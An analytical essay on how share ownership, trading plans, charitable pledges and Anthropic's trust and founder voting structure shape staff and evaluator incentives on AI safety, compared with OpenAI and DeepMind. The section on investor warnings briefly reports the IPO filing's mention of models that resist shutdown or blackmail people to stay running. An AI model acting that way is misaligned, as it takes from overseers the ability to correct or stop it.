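An employee's expected loss depends heavily on how likely her action is to cause the delay. An engineer who signs a letter with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it has an expected loss of $88 on an average shareholding. A tester whose report has a 1 in 10 chance of causing it has an expected loss of $88,000. An executive who decides to delay bears the whole loss, and executives tend to hold more shares.

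Owning shares can also encourage caution. If the delay costs shareholders 2 per cent but removes a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would halve the share price, it saves them 2.5 per cent on average. Shareholders have much less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people, or that will happen after they have sold. A share price also cannot fall below zero, so a disaster that bankrupts the company costs them the same however many people it kills.

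Owning shares gives Anthropic's staff a financial reason to favour some safety laws and resist others. A law that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the average employee $4.4 million and a founder $2 billion. But staff could gain from a law that reassured customers or made careless rivals slow down.

### When staff can sell

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Most must then use trading plans, in which they choose the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many have to wait 60 days before the first sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The founders cannot sell most of their shares for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

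The plans make it harder for employees to trade on inside information, so managers can speak more openly with them. This is good for safety if more people hear about a failed test as a result. But a fixed sale date can also give an employee a reason to delay bad news. If she is due to sell $2 million of shares on 10 March, and a report she could finish on 1 March would lower the price by 2 per cent, she can save $40,000 by taking two more weeks over it.

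Selling shares makes it easier to speak out. An employee with $5 million in the bank can resign without worrying about her rent, and she no longer loses money if the company's value falls. Some staff could sell before the listing. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged a sale in which shareholders, including current and former employees, sold $4.66 billion of shares at about $26 each (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026)). If critics have kept quiet because they hold shares, more of them should speak up as they sell during 2027, but the sales should make little difference if most staff simply agree with the company.

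### Should safety evaluators be paid in cash?

Test results often leave room for judgement. One alarming answer in a thousand may be a serious fault or a fluke, and an evaluator with $44 million of shares may be more inclined to call it a fluke without noticing her bias. A release delay would not make her poorer if the company paid her entirely in cash.

Other industries have adopted similar rules. American auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, said that banks should pay risk-control staff independently of the business units those staff oversee. Anthropic accepts that outside evaluators should not own its shares, and the conflict of interest seems no smaller for an employee doing similar work.

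The best objection is that shares make a negative verdict more credible, because colleagues and regulators have good reason to listen when an evaluator who stands to lose $880,000 says that a model is dangerous. To see how far this helps, suppose one in five new models is dangerous and shares make an evaluator more reluctant to flag any model.

| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator with shares |
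|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models she flags | 90% | 60% |
| Safe models she flags | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that a model she flags is dangerous | 69% | 94% |
| Chance that a model she clears is dangerous | 3% | 9% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off. The shareholder's warnings are more reliable, but she gives fewer of them, and her reassurances are less reliable. If releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one, as most people who worry about AI believe, the company should prefer the evaluator paid in cash.

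Anthropic could afford to pay its evaluators in cash instead of stock. In June 2026 it had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for stock units, spread over an average of about two years, or roughly $2 million a year per employee. Paying 100 evaluators that amount in cash would cost about $200 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of the $35 billion the company took in during the year to September. Recruitment is a bigger obstacle, because an evaluator who had chosen cash in 2023 would have missed out on a fortune, and good people might move to teams that still got shares. The company could reduce this problem by giving evaluators shares in a broad fund instead.

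Paying evaluators in cash would also not change the incentives of the executives and directors, some of whom hold billions of dollars of shares. Evaluators advise on whether to release a model, but the executives and directors make the final decision.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this problem himself in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to work at Anthropic. In an essay about the move, he put at least a 10 per cent chance on the technology such companies were building destroying humanity's future. He also took seriously the worry that working there would distort his views. A critic could say that someone who sees this danger should at least refuse the shares.

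Refusing them would remove the financial conflict and make his later praise of the company easier to believe. But he would also give up money he could donate, perhaps to safety research that no company would fund. Other influences would remain, since he would still depend on his managers for interesting work and on his colleagues for friendship. The critic's argument is strongest for people whose job is to judge the company's safety, and weaker for someone whose opinion hardly affects a release.

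### Giving the shares away

Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026)). They can revoke the pledge until they hand over the shares. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

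If a founder with $20 billion keeps the promise, he will have about $4 billion left. A 2 per cent fall in the share price would then cost him $80 million and his charities $320 million. He would lose much less personally than he would have without the pledge, but he would also have an unselfish reason to protect the price. Someone who believes that $320 million could save tens of thousands of lives may find that reason more persuasive than greed and be more willing to admit to it.

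For staff, Anthropic's matching scheme can even increase the amount at stake. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one they give. Those who joined later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company matches each share with one more. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of employees take part.

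Suppose an early employee has $100 million of vested shares and pledges $50 million. Anthropic adds $150 million, so her charities can expect $200 million. Before the pledge, a 2 per cent fall in the share price would have cost her $2 million. Now it would cost her $1 million and her charities $4 million. If she values a dollar for her charities at more than a quarter of a dollar for herself, the fall matters more to her than it would have before the pledge.

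This effect ends once the charity has sold the shares, because the money no longer depends on Anthropic's success. But many employees cannot give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so for now most of the promised money still depends on the share price. Charities that expect these gifts also have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Any that evaluate AI models or campaign for AI laws may find it harder to criticise the company.

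The company has also created a Public Benefit Fund with 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund can receive another 2 per cent, if the board agrees, each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline it has not yet disclosed. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion could increase the fund's value to about $158 billion. Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Together with the founders' pledge and the matching scheme, about 20 per cent of the company's shares are meant for public purposes.

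This giving makes it less plausible that Anthropic's leaders mainly want personal luxury. It is weaker evidence about how they will treat a safety law that reduces the company's value, because a person could oppose such a law to protect the value of their donations.

### The trust that appoints directors

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can delay a model at its shareholders' expense to serve its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue its directors for failing to balance profit with that purpose, and in a listed company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many Anthropic employees will own enough to sue, but people harmed by a model cannot sue on these grounds unless they also own that much.

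The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to apply more pressure. Its five trustees hold a single special share with no financial value, so their wealth should not depend on the share price, unlike that of the founders and staff. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who can break a tie, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The trust therefore fully controls only three of the four appointments that NPR attributes to it.

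So the trust can count on three of the seven seats. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a model's release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them, and by then the model might be in use.

The seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a majority of them decides how to use it. The first draft of the prospectus left control with the trust, and the share was added later (Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026)). The share protects the company from investors who might demand faster releases, but it also makes the founders less dependent on the trust.

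The trust can also be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests. Together they hold about $373 billion of equity, a quarter of the company's value at listing, so a long delay could give them a shared financial motive to oppose the trustees.

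One safeguard is that a single founder who believed in the trust could save it. If each of the seven founders independently had a 90 per cent chance of voting to dissolve it, they would all do so less than half the time. But they have worked together since before they founded the company, so their votes would hardly be independent. Another safeguard is that employees have special shares with votes on certain matters. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, these votes depend almost entirely on how much equity employees have pledged to charity, so the staff with the most say would be those who had pledged the most. They may care more than others about the mission, but the matching scheme shows that they may not care less about the share price.

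Nobody has yet seen the trust overrule the founders on a safety decision. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026, which Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, attributed partly to agreement between the trust and the founders. He added that they had felt they were "leading the pack" at the time. Agreement in those circumstances is little evidence of what the trustees could do if the founders wanted to release a model because a rival was ahead. Even winning a board vote might not settle the matter, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Altman in 2023.

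### What investors were told

Anthropic warned investors that its mission could cost them money. It said in its filing that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of its shares, and that it may delay or abandon business opportunities (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Nor does Anthropic promise in the prospectus that the mission will succeed: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026)).

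The risks described in Anthropic's IPO filing are unusual for a share sale. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that they include models that resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. The filing also says that self-improving AI could produce new models faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard them.

Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of conviction. They still make it a little easier for directors to be careful, because a shareholder who sues over a delayed release will have a weaker case if the company warned of delays in its prospectus.

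Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety. On his reading, the company's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If he is right, what investors could lose from a slowdown depends largely on what governments and rivals do. Amodei sounded less conditional on listing day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes his promise to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems are safe. The prospectus deserves more weight where the two differ, because companies can be liable for misleading statements in such documents.

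The listing also brings Anthropic's staff under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, so an employee who believes the company has misled shareholders about its safety testing can now report it with legal protection from retaliation.

### OpenAI's foundation and DeepMind's parent company

At OpenAI, by contrast, the body that oversees the company also owns a large part of it. In October 2025 OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the foundation's stake at about 26 per cent, worth $130 billion, and Microsoft's at 27 per cent, which leaves roughly 47 per cent for employees and other investors.

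| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Overseer's financial stake | None | $130 billion in October 2025 |
| Power over the board | Elects three of seven directors and nominates a fourth | Appoints and removes all directors |
| Directors' duty on safety | Balance it with shareholders' interests | Disregard shareholders' financial interests |
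| Power to halt a release | Only through the directors | A foundation committee can order it |

OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. Its directors cannot consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk limits. But the foundation and the company had almost identical boards in October 2025. The main exception was Zico Kolter, who leads the committee and cannot sit on the company's board.

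The foundation's wealth also depends on the company it supervises. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) presented this as an advantage because the non-profit would have more to spend on its mission as the company grew. But a release delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 2 per cent would cost the foundation $2.6 billion, some of which it had meant to spend on curing diseases. Anthropic's trustees do not face that particular conflict. Whether OpenAI's strict rules outweigh the conflict depends on how independently Kolter's committee acts when a delay would be expensive.

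Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose value depends less on AI than Anthropic's because it also earns money from search, advertising and YouTube. If a law cut the value of AI businesses by 10 per cent, and AI models accounted for a quarter of Alphabet's value, an employee with $10 million of Alphabet shares would lose $250,000, while one with $10 million of Anthropic shares would lose $1 million. The real gap is probably narrower, since AI is now part of Google's search business and Alphabet owns a stake in Anthropic.

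A much smaller proportion of staff seem to have signed the July 2026 appeal at Google and DeepMind than at Anthropic. If shares were the main thing keeping staff quiet, DeepMind's employees should be the most outspoken. Shares may still have some effect, but the difference in signing suggests that other differences between the companies can easily outweigh it.

### Research on shares and silence

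No study has yet measured how equity affects what AI companies' staff say to regulators. The closest evidence comes from accounting fraud. In 2016 Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found that American companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances than similar companies that had not misreported. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were also more likely to avoid allegations by whistleblowers. This fits the idea that options discourage employees from speaking out. But the researchers could not assign options at random, and a company that was generous with options may also have treated its staff better in other ways.

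Researchers studying chief executives have found better ways to separate cause from effect. Many companies set option grants in multi-year cycles, so the size of a grant jumps at times that have little to do with the company's prospects. Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend (2017) used these jumps to show that a 10 per cent increase in new options made the share price 2.8 to 4.2 per cent more volatile, mainly because executives increased the company's borrowing. Todd Gormley, David Matsa and Todd Milbourn (2013) studied companies whose risk of lawsuits rose suddenly when scientists found that a chemical their workers used was carcinogenic. Executives whose options gave them less to gain from big rises in the share price did more to reduce risk, for example by holding more cash and borrowing less.

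These results apply only partly to Anthropic. New options can encourage gambling because the holder gains if the price rises and loses nothing more once it falls below the exercise price. Anthropic's options have an average exercise price of $2.91 and its shares listed at $83, so option holders lose almost as much as ordinary shareholders when the price drops. Also, executives who borrow too much mainly endanger their own companies, while a dangerous AI model could harm people with no connection to its developer.

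A researcher could use Anthropic's matching scheme to test whether a larger charitable stake changes what staff are willing to say. People who joined just before 17 May 2024 can have half of their vested shares matched three for one, while those who joined just after can have only a quarter matched one for one. The two groups should otherwise be similar, as long as nobody timed their arrival to get the better terms. The researcher could ask both groups anonymously which safety rules they support and whether they would report a concern to a regulator. Any difference in their answers would suggest that the larger stake has an effect. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so few people joined within a month or two of the cut-off, and the survey could detect only a large effect.
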